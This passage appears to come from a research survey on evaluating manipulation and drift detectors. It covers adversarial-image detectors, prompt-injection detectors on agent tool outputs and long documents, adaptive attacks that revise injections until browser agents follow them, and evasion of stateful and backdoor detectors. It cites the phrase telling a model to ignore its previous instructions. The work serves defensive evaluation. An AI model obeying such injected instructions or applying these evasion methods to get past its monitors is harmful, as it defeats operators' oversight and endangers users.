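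Detectron, the method that Ginsberg and colleagues propose, tests whether the training data determine the right answers for the new inputs. Suppose a lender's model has never seen applicants over 80. One model could approve them all and another refuse them all, and both could fit the training data equally well. Detectron looks for such cases in three steps:

1. It trains new models of the same type as the original. They have to agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on the new inputs as often as possible.
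2. It does the same with normal inputs that the original model has not seen, and repeats this 100 times with different samples.
3. It raises an alarm if the new models disagree with the original more often on the new inputs than they did in 95% of the normal samples.

Agreement on the training data takes priority over disagreement on the new inputs. With ten new inputs, each disagreement counts for 1/11 as much as a correct answer on the training data, so disagreeing on all ten doesn't make up for one additional training mistake. A second version of the test compares the models' combined uncertainty, measured by the entropy of their average prediction, and usually detects more.

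The table compares this second version with the best of seven older tests in each case, at a 5% false-positive rate. The photographs are a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. The tissue images and heart patients come from hospitals or health systems not in the training data.

| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Best older test | 33% | 52% | 74% |
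| Photographs | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| Tissue images | Best older test | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Tissue images | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart patients | Best older test | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Heart patients | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |

Each rate comes from 100 random samples, so differences of a few points, such as those for 10 or 20 photographs, could be chance. Detectron's advantage on small batches of tissue images and patient records is much too large to be chance. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) also describes Detectron as the best method for fewer than 100 inputs.

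The experiments are weaker evidence that Detectron distinguishes harmful drift from harmless drift. All three drifts in the table made the original model less accurate, so the comparison doesn't show how often Detectron would flag harmless drift. Disagreement shows that the training data don't determine the answer, but the original model may still be right. The test can also miss harmful drift if the type of model is too simple to disagree on the new inputs without losing accuracy on the old ones.

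Detectron needs the training data and has to train new models for every batch. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes D3M, which also relies on disagreement between models but doesn't need the training data after deployment. In the paper's experiments on images and health records, D3M's detection rates varied more from run to run, so an operator would have to put more effort into choosing the settings.

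## Controlled experiments with fixed attacks

Researchers usually test a manipulation detector by running known attacks against the protected model and counting how many of the altered inputs the detector flags. They also run the detector on clean inputs to measure its false-positive rate. The attacks are fixed in the sense that their designers did not take the detector under test into account. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) says the usual assumption for images is that the attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know about the detector.

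A detection rate measured against a fixed attack is an upper limit on what the detector would achieve against an attacker who knows about it. That attacker could use the same attack, and would switch to another only if it evaded the detector more often. Liu therefore calls the detection rates in *Passing the Test You Trained On* upper bounds. This limitation doesn't apply to false-positive rates, because they don't depend on an attacker.

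### How the design affects the rate

Some altered inputs fail to fool the model, and a detector's measured detection rate depends on whether they are counted. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts only images that changed the model's prediction. Suppose 400 of 1,000 altered images fool a model, and the detector flags 360 of those and 60 of the other 600. Its detection rate is 90% if only successful attacks count and 42% if all altered images do. The higher rate is more relevant to an operator who wants to prevent wrong answers, and the lower rate to one who wants to notice failed attempts.

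A detector's precision, the share of flagged inputs that are in fact altered, also depends on how common altered inputs are (the base-rate effect). *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses equal numbers of clean and altered images and sets the threshold for a 2% false-positive rate. At that threshold, a detector that catches 90% of attacks has a precision of 98% in the test, but only 0.4% if one image in 10,000 is altered.

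The choice of training data probably has the largest effect. *NeuroTrace* (2026) uses three designs. A detector may be trained and tested on the same attack, trained on a mixture of attacks and tested on each separately, or trained on attacks computed from inside the model and tested on attacks that use only the model's answers. The paper does not call the mixed design "attack-agnostic", because the detector was trained on every attack in the test. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a separate detector for each of five attacks, and also trains one on a single attack and tests it on the other four. Only a test with an unfamiliar attack resembles the situation of an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect.

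*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four detectors on tabular records of network traffic. Each caught at least 99.9% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The paper describes these figures as upper limits, not estimates of performance in the field. The detectors had trained on all six families of attack in the test, and a random split of the records can put very similar ones from the same attack into both the training and the test data.

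### Eight image detectors

In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors of adversarial images under the same conditions on four datasets. The study is old, but researchers still use its detectors as baselines. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, compares its method with two of them, feature squeezing and MagNet, and with the Mahalanobis detector.

The table shows average results for photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). Black-box attacks use only the model's answers, while white-box attacks use its internal workings. The false-positive rates come from the black-box tests.

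| Detector | Signal | False-positive rate | Black-box attacks detected | White-box attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFAD | Confidence of extra classifiers attached to the model's layers | 11.0% | 95% | 50% |
| NIC | Unusual activations within and between layers | 10.0% | 80% | 86% |
| Kernel density and dropout | Distance from normal data; unstable predictions | 7.0% | 77% | 49% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in prediction after simplifying the image | 5.1% | 75% | 35% |
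| NSS | Statistics used to judge image quality | 0.5% | 68% | 54% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Spread of distances to neighbours | 6.2% | 68% | 59% |
| DNR | Low confidence of extra classifiers | 10.0% | 49% | 34% |
| MagNet | Error after rebuilding the image | 0.5% | 24% | 40% |

The ranking is unfair because SFAD raised about 22 times as many false alarms as MagNet. NSS may well be the more useful detector for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, although it ranks in the middle. MagNet's threshold was meant to give a false-positive rate of 5% on these images but gave 0.5%, so a better-chosen threshold would have caught more attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues also left out MagNet's second step, in which the classifier receives the rebuilt image and may classify it correctly even if no alarm was raised.

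Averages also don't show how much each detector's rate depends on the attack. The next table gives detection rates for four of the detectors on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The percentages in the first column are the most an attack may change each colour value, as a share of that value's range.

| Attack | Density and dropout | LID | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 6% | 33% | 81% | 35% | 3% |
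| One step, 13% | 0.1% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Many steps, 6% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Many steps, 6%, prepared on a similar model | 0.3% | 0.8% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Many steps, small total change | 37% | 31% | 74% | 0.6% |
| Random squares (black-box) | 0% | 86% | 18% | 94% |
| HopSkipJump (black-box) | 28% | 88% | 84% | 0.6% |

Many of these results fit the detectors' assumptions. MagNet relies on reconstruction error, so it missed nearly all the fainter one-step alterations and caught all the stronger ones. Feature squeezing assumes that simplifying an image undoes the attack. That assumption often held for small changes, but the detector flagged only 0.2% of the stronger many-step attacks, compared with 5% of clean images. Simplification apparently changed the model's wrong predictions on those attacks less than its correct predictions on clean images.

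Kernel density and LID each detected about 99% of the images altered by the same many-step attack when Aldahdooh and colleagues prepared the images on the protected model itself. When they used a model that differed by one added dropout layer, both rates fell below 1%. Both detectors were trained on altered images made with the protected model. An attacker without access to that model would have to use a substitute, so the 99% rates would be a poor guide to what the operator could expect.

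NSS depends on its training in the same way. It was trained on a many-step attack that limits the change to each colour value. On the house-number images, it caught 95.5% of those altered by a weaker version of this attack and 99.95% of those altered by a stronger one. When the same algorithm instead limited the total change to the image, NSS caught as few as 0.4%, slightly below its false-positive rate.

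NIC gave the most even results. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of more varied photographs, it detected every altered image from all 21 attacks, at a false-positive rate of 10%. Such uniform success is a little suspicious, because NIC may have been responding to something else the altered images had in common, such as how the researchers had processed them. Running clean images through the same processing would be a simple check.

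### Prompt injections in tool outputs

Liu compared 15 prompt-injection detectors and two language models used as judges, testing them on the records, lists and confirmation messages that an agent's tools return. A detector protecting an agent has to screen this kind of text, but earlier comparisons had mostly used collections of prompts or documents. Liu took the tool outputs from two benchmarks of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench covers customer service at a retailer and an airline.

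Both benchmarks list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. The data contained no planted attacks at this stage, so all 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench were harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

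This labelling method replaced a simpler one that failed. Liu had first searched each output for the text of the attack, but AgentDojo changes where long lines break when it formats an output. The search therefore missed every output containing one of the main attacks and labelled it harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have seemed to raise false alarms.

AgentDojo comes with its own attacks. τ-bench has none, so Liu added instructions from the InjecAgent collection to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. A third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

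The table shows the two judges and seven of the detectors. The false-positive rates are for clean outputs at the default threshold, and the detection rates are for the threshold that gives 1% false positives on each benchmark.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
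| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen) | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama) | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

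A single false alarm can stop a whole task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the clean AgentDojo outputs, and 69% of the tasks contained at least one flagged output, close to the 71% expected with 3.5 outputs per task (1 − 0.7³·⁵). Some of the alarms make little sense to a person. For example, PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message that only confirmed a password change.

PIGuard also shows how misleading the AUROC can be. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.83, and at the default threshold it caught 73% of injections while flagging 20% of harmless outputs. At 1% false positives it caught only 2.1%, because a few harmless outputs scored higher than nearly all of the injections. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, which favours the detectors because an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. The detection rate at 1% false positives can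 also depend on very few outputs. For the Llama judge on AgentDojo, its 95% interval runs from 27% to 75%.

A detector's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Liu measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, though with so few detectors, neither figure rules out a moderate relationship. False-positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. However, false-positive rates on ordinary text did not predict those on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged only 3.8% of a mixture of software documentation, emails and web pages.

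### Why the training data matter

Liu could examine the training data of two detectors. One of them, PIGuard, was trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as whole emails with and without a planted instruction. These inputs included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from its test half. Liu used only the test half for the main results, which lowered PIGuard's detection rate only slightly, from 97.9% with both halves to 95.1%. The individual attacks in the test half were new to PIGuard, but their style and the surrounding emails were not.

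PIGuard had also been trained on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Training on an instruction apparently did not help PIGuard detect it within different text. However, only nine instructions were new, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

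Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks, although its training data contained no exact copies of the attacks that Liu searched for. The data may still have contained paraphrased attacks, which the search could not find. Horizon-Labs was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, which resemble the outputs an agent receives. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs.

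This explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs better than some of the other detectors. Sheltron was also trained on data from agents, yet it caught 95% of injections on τ-bench and only 20% on AgentDojo. Prismor was trained on prompts and still caught 72% on AgentDojo. Liu attributes Prismor's result to AgentDojo's use of phrases typical of malicious prompts, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Detection therefore depends on the wording of the attack as well as the form of the text around it.

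Detection rates also depended on the attacker's goal. Some of BIPIA's planted instructions are for tasks unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, whose training included BIPIA data, caught 93% of these. The next best detector caught 39%, and no other detector or judge exceeded 20%. The Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those meant to change how the model answered the user's question. Its prompt was about unrequested actions, so a different prompt might have given a different result.

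Changing the input format reduced false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of detection. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, however, PIGuard still detected only 3.0% of injections. Specifying in Sheltron's input that a text came from a tool cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. An operator can easily make such changes, but they don't replace suitable training data.

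The study has one author, and both agent environments are simulated. Real web pages and documents are messier than AgentDojo's records, so the exact percentages would probably not hold in practice. Placing the injections in product names may also have favoured some detectors.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin measured how much testing detectors on familiar data can inflate their results. The detectors were activation probes, and the experiment used 18 datasets with about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. In the ordinary test, Fomin trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. In the stricter test, Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset, counting two similar datasets as one.

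With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 in the stricter one. With three other language models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Results varied more across individual datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Results also depended on the language model. A probe on the Llama model caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, which it had not been trained on, while one on a small Qwen model caught none.

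One possible reason for the gap is the shortcut described earlier, in which a probe detects the source of a prompt instead of an attack. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But the shortcut can't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points when Fomin looked only at datasets that contained both kinds of prompt and excluded one that was 95% malicious. Removing 14 features that seemed to identify datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features caused the gap.

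Part of the drop in AUROC may come from Fomin's pooling of scores from 17 separately trained probes in the stricter test, since a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in each. Accuracy also fell on individual datasets, where this problem doesn't arise, so the loss is real, though perhaps not exactly 8.4 points for the Llama model. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets failed to close the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

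Fomin also tested two ready-made text classifiers. Deepset's detector caught 96.6% of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), 99.8% of harmful requests and over 99.9% of injections in external data. But it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, so it did only slightly better than flagging everything. ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts, close to its rate on ordinary text in Liu's study, but caught only 8% of injections in external data.

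A judge's results can change greatly with the wording of its prompt. Fomin tested the same Llama model with four different prompts, each on about 10,000 texts.

| Instructions to the judge | Injections detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Question with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

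The security-analyst prompt mainly made the judge flag more inputs, including 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, a rate that would make it useless for screening an inbox. Naming the type of attack in the prompt both doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms. An operator therefore learns little from a single result for "a language model as judge" unless the study also gives the prompt. For comparison, the activation probe detected 68.2% of the injections with 3.4% false positives, even though it had not been trained on these datasets.

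### Long documents

Agents and other language-model systems also read texts much longer than a typical tool output. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on scientific papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, many of them thousands of tokens long. They generated 100 artificial documents of each kind and also used real ones, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron. The planted text was written to look as if it came from someone in authority. In a paper, for example, it said that the conference organizers had already decided to accept the work and that the reviewer had to give it a high score.

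The table gives the lowest and highest rates over the four kinds of artificial document.

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Injected documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier from ProtectAI | 0% | 0% |
| Embedding-vector detector | 0% | 0% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 86–100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 95–100% |
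| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 79–100% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 2–63% |
| PIShield | 0% | 15–87% |

Four of the nine detectors classified every document the same way, whether or not it contained an attack. Results on the real documents were similar. Liu and colleagues conclude that all the detectors have either too many false alarms or too many misses. That seems a little too negative about PIShield, though its value depends heavily on the kind of document. It flagged none of the clean documents and caught 87% of the attacks in code reviews, 66% of those in papers, and 15% of those in email threads.

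Document length may not be the main cause of these failures. The DistilBERT classifier is probably the one that the study of tool outputs excluded because it flagged every sample of software documentation and even some plain sentences about topics such as the weather. If so, its false alarms would have nothing to do with length. The *LongPIBench* experiment that varied the length of the same paper tested methods for preventing injections from working, not the detectors. All the detectors also faced the same type of attack, an appeal to authority, and some may never have been trained on it.

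Detectors that read a document in pieces are more likely to raise false alarms on longer documents. If a detector splits a 10,000-token paper into 20 pieces, and each harmless piece has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, the detector flags 33% of harmless papers. To flag only 1%, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per piece. Liu and colleagues tried several piece sizes and found that smaller pieces led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. No size gave a good balance for any detector.

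A detector's results on one kind of text may be a poor predictor of its results on another. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and τ-bench, but between 41% and 95% of the harmless long documents. Before installing a detector, an operator can check for false alarms by running it on a few thousand of the organisation's own documents. Measuring the detection rate takes more work, because someone has to plant attacks in those documents, and the result will apply only to attacks of that kind.

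## Tests against attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attacker knows that a detector exists and looks for inputs that mislead the model without raising an alarm. For example, a dishonest broker who learned that a lender checks only incomes above 100,000 would inflate an applicant's income to 95,000. Anyone who profits from misleading a model has a reason to adapt, so such attackers are likely to target a deployed detector eventually.

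### What makes a test credible

An attacker may know only whether each attempt raised an alarm, may also know what the detector measures, or may have a complete copy of it. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, and Karkar and colleagues both published their detectors' code, so an attacker could practise on a copy. Full access may therefore be more common than some researchers suggest. Liang and colleagues call it an extreme case, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, consider it rare because it would take something like a compromised server or a disloyal employee. Operators rarely know how much attackers have found out, so a test that assumes full knowledge is the safer guide.

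The detection rate per attempt is also a poor measure of how well a detector stops a persistent attacker. If a detector misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 64 tries has a 96% chance of getting at least one past it. If it misses only 1%, the chance is still 47%.

Who runs the test also matters. One successful attack proves that a detector is vulnerable, but an attack may fail because the detector is strong or because the attack was weak. Designers who test their own detector have little reason to look for a stronger attack once theirs has failed, while an independent team usually wants its attack to succeed.

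### Image detectors tested by their designers

Karkar and colleagues, whose detector follows an image's path through the network, started with altered images that fooled the model but raised an alarm. They then tried to change these images further to avoid the alarm while still fooling the model. The table shows how often this worked on small colour photographs for their detector and the Mahalanobis detector.

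| What the attacker knows | Training of the main model | Got past Karkar's detector | Got past the Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an image raises an alarm | Ordinary | 16.5% | 25.7% |
| Whether an image raises an alarm | Adapted to make paths more regular | 6.8% | 12.9% |
| Also which features the detector uses | Adapted to make paths more regular | 14% | – |

Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection fell from nearly 100% to 85% at worst, but the 85% applies only to the model with adapted training. With the ordinary model, the detector initially caught 98.6% of the images that fooled the model. Of those detected images, 16.5% later got past the detector, which leaves a detection rate of about 82%. The better-informed attacker might have lowered that rate further, but they report no test of that attacker on the ordinary model.

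The researchers acknowledge that their stronger attack could probably be improved. The detector decides using a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose output changes in jumps, so an attacker cannot calculate which small change would lower the score. This makes the usual attack methods harder to apply, but others exist for random forests. However, the best version of the detector combines two random forests, and the researchers tested only one, so the full version may be harder to evade.

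Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full access. Their detector treats the activations of successive layers like the words of a sentence and classifies them with a network designed to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Against adaptive attacks on small colour photographs, it caught 50.67% of altered images. After five rounds of retraining on new adaptive attacks, it caught 95.74%. The AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.99, so the detector got better at separating altered from clean images rather than just flagging more of both.

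The lower figure is probably a better estimate of how the detector would perform against a new kind of attack. The retrained detector was tested on the same attack method used to retrain it, with only 20 steps per image, so its recovery doesn't show how well it would detect a different method or an attack with more steps.

Wang and colleagues also tested the retrained detector while varying how much weight the attack gave to evading it. With no weight, the altered images fooled the classifier 96% of the time, and the detector caught 98.12% of them. With a weight of 0.8, they fooled the classifier only 48% of the time, and the detector still caught 98.15%. An attacker who takes the detector into account should do at least as well as one who ignores it. This one did worse, so the attack may have been poorly designed, and the high detection rates are weak evidence that the detector is robust.

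Liang and colleagues reported a weaker result for a detector that simplifies an image and checks whether the predicted class changes. It works much like feature squeezing, but adjusts the amount of simplification to the complexity of the image. It caught 95% of altered images from fixed attacks. Attackers who knew about it succeeded 67.37% of the time, which the researchers describe as a remarkable reduction. If those attacks would otherwise always have succeeded, the detector stopped about a third of them. An attacker with two images to choose from, each with an independent 67% chance of success, would succeed with at least one 89% of the time.

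### Why designers' tests tend to be too weak

Detectors have done much worse in independent tests. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found that attackers who knew about the detectors could defeat all of them.

The difference can be explained without dishonesty, because designing a good attack takes different skills from designing a detector and often requires a new idea for each detector. Designers tend to reuse an attack that worked on another detector, and it may miss the weaknesses of their own. For example, Karkar and colleagues modelled their stronger attack on one that Carlini and Wagner had used against the kernel density detector, which measures something different from what their own detector measures.

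Designers may also think a detector is strong when it has only obstructed one method of attack. If they cannot calculate how changing an image affects the detector's score, their attack may fail even though many images would fool the detector. Two checks can expose this problem. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a genuine one of another class. Giving the attack more steps should never make it less successful. If either check fails, the attack was too weak to test the detector.

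### Prompt injections revised after each failure

Language models have made adaptive tests easier to run, because one model can rewrite an injection after it fails against another. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks get past defenses that withstand fixed ones.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured the difference for browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user. They collected prompt injections from real websites and inserted them into rewritten versions of the pages. They tested each of seven agents on 1,024 cases, which each had a user's task, a page and a goal for the attacker. The first attempt used the original injection. After each failure, a program revised the injection based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in total. The researchers used a test fixed in advance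 to determine whether the attacker had reached the goal.

The last column covers only goals that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message. The other goals were about what the agent told the user.

| Agent | Success on the first attempt | Success within 64 attempts | Success within 64 attempts, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
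| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

An agent's resistance to the original injection is a poor predictor of its resistance to revised attacks. Kimi K2 followed the original injection in only about six of the 1,024 cases, fewer than Sonnet 5, but after revision it was the easiest agent to mislead and Sonnet 5 was the hardest. The original injections may have failed so often partly because their writers designed them for other agents. The study included its newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, only in the fixed tests.

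The agents in these results had no separate detector. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of it. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small classifier they trained on pairs of pages that were identical except that one contained an injection. If it flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked and continued the task.

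| | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed on the first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attacks that succeed within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attacks that succeed within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| The same, for goals that change something | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Average number of attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

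The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but first-attempt successes fell by only two-thirds, from about 41 cases to 14. If the injections that worked had been as easy to detect as the others, only about two would have remained. Perhaps the more effective injections are also harder to detect. Some may also have succeeded because of the block, since keeping the agent from reading a page may be enough to disrupt its task, which is what some attackers want.

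After revision, 862 attacks on the protected agent succeeded. Of these, 848 got past the detector, and the other 14 succeeded even though it had blocked the page.

Some cases were much harder for the attacker than others. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, a 60% success rate after eight attempts would have grown to 84% after 16 and to over 99.9% after 64. The actual rates were 70% after 16 attempts and 84% after 64. The success rate was still rising between 16 and 64 attempts, so more attempts would probably have raised it further.

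Chen and colleagues tested their own detector, but they had little to gain from reporting that it failed to stop most attacks, which makes the result more believable. The simulated attacker received a record of the agent's steps after each failure, which most real attackers wouldn't have. The test covered only one agent, one page format and one way of revising injections, so the figure could be higher or lower than 84% in other settings.

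### Query sequences and hidden triggers

An attacker who knows how a stateful detector compares queries can try to make related queries look unrelated. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) reported that adapting attacks this way raised their success rate against recent detectors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

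The result is a serious problem for operators who rely on Blacklight alone. Keeping a record of queries can still help, because an attacker has to learn how the detector behaves and may raise alarms while doing so. Whether those alarms help depends on whether the operator investigates the account or only rejects the query.

STRIP looks for hidden triggers by blending an image with others, so it depends on the trigger working on almost any image. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang and colleagues (2021) found that backdoors that work only on certain kinds of image can evade STRIP and several other detectors. This restriction may matter little to an attacker who wants to target only one kind of image, such as stop signs.

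### Poisoned data streams

Manipulation can also target drift detectors. An attacker who can add false records to a stream may cause false alarms or delay true ones.

In the earlier CUSUM example, the sum tends to rise only if the error rate exceeds 20%. If the normal rate is 10%, an attacker can cause a false alarm by adding records that the model gets wrong. The observed error rate passes 20% once these make up more than a ninth of the stream. Hiding a real rise from 10% to 30% takes more added records. Even if the model gets all of them right, they have to make up a third of the stream to bring the observed rate back down to 20%.

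The difference is larger for a detector that compares input distributions in large batches. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm at a distance of about 0.02. An attacker could produce that distance by filling about 2% of the batch with false records that have extreme values. To halve the distance that a real drift produces, the attacker would have to fill half of the batch with records that look like the reference sample.

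Hinder and colleagues proved that some drifts fit a detector's window so closely that the detector cannot find them. An attacker who controls the timing of records may find it easier to evade detection by producing such a drift.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on where the labels come from. To add false results to a lender's error series, an attacker would have to take out loans and repay them or default. A spam filter that learns from users' reports is much easier to attack, since anyone with enough accounts can supply labels.

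Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks that add individual false records from attacks that imitate a new pattern in the data. Individual records may resemble noise, which a detector can learn to discount, but a consistent false pattern is harder to filter out because it looks like real drift.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns a compressed version of the current data and reconstructs each record from it. If the reconstruction error grows, the data have probably changed. MagNet also uses reconstruction error, but this detector keeps learning from the stream, so it could gradually learn to treat false records as normal. To limit the influence of such records, Korycki and Krawczyk modified the network's training method and its energy function, which measures how well a record fits what the network has learned.

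They also introduced Relative Loss of Robustness, a measure of how a detector's performance changes as the amount of false data increases. This is useful because a detector that works well with 1% false records may fail with 10%. In experiments on fully and partially labeled streams, they found the new detector robust and effective. But the detector's designers ran these experiments themselves, and varying the amount of false data doesn't test how the detector handles an attacker who designs the data specifically to defeat it.

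*Handling adversarial concept drift in streaming data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes a detector for attackers who change their inputs to evade a classifier and try to conceal the drift this causes. The system trains two classifiers on separate sets of features. One makes the decisions that users see, the other stays hidden, and growing disagreement between them triggers an alarm. For example, a lender could make decisions from income and employment and use credit history and address for the hidden classifier. If a broker learned to win approval by changing the reported income, the hidden classifier's features would stay the same, and the two classifiers would start to disagree.

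The method needs labels only to confirm a drift and retrain the classifiers. In the researchers' experiments on simulated attacks, it used labels for less than 6% of the data on average. The features must contain enough information to train two good classifiers, and using only half of the features for decisions may make those decisions less accurate. The method also relies on attackers not knowing about the hidden classifier. An attacker who did know could try to change both sets of features, although some features, such as a credit history held by another company, may be hard to change.

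An operator can reduce the harm from either kind of poisoning by not letting alarms trigger retraining automatically. DDM trains a replacement model on the examples it has stored since the warning, so an attacker who causes a false alarm may also supply part of the new training data. If someone inspects those examples before training begins, a false alarm takes some of that person's time but does not damage the model, so this is practical only if alarms are rare.

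### What detectors cost an attacker

Few designers claim that their detector stops every attacker. Liang and colleagues say that theirs "raises the bar", and others describe detectors as one layer of protection among several. A detector that only delays an attacker can still be useful if the delay is long enough for other checks to catch the attack.

In the BrowseSafe-Guard test, the average attacker needed 75% more attempts with the detector than without it. Without it, attackers succeeded in 79% of cases within eight attempts. With it, they had not reached that rate after 16, so the detector at least doubled the number of attempts needed for the same success rate. Doubling the attempts may add little work for a program that revises injections automatically. It would deter more people if each attempt required a new loan application with a new set of identity documents.

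Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker. Suppose someone makes 17 attempts through the operator's own service, and each has an independent 30% chance of being flagged. The chance of causing no alarm is about 0.2%, and the average number of alarms is five. But BrowseSafe-Guard also flagged 6.93% of clean pages, so about one in 200 ordinary users would cause five or more alarms while reading 17 pages, or about 5,000 people to investigate per million users. An attacker who practises on a separate copy of the agent and detector may never cause these alarms.

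Some evidence supports using a detector as an additional layer. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to carry out tasks on pages with the original injections, and separately asked the same models whether those pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page in the separate test. A second call to the same model could therefore have stopped many of these attacks, but with more false alarms. However, these injections were fixed, and an attacker could revise them to mislead the model both when it carries out the task and when it checks the page.

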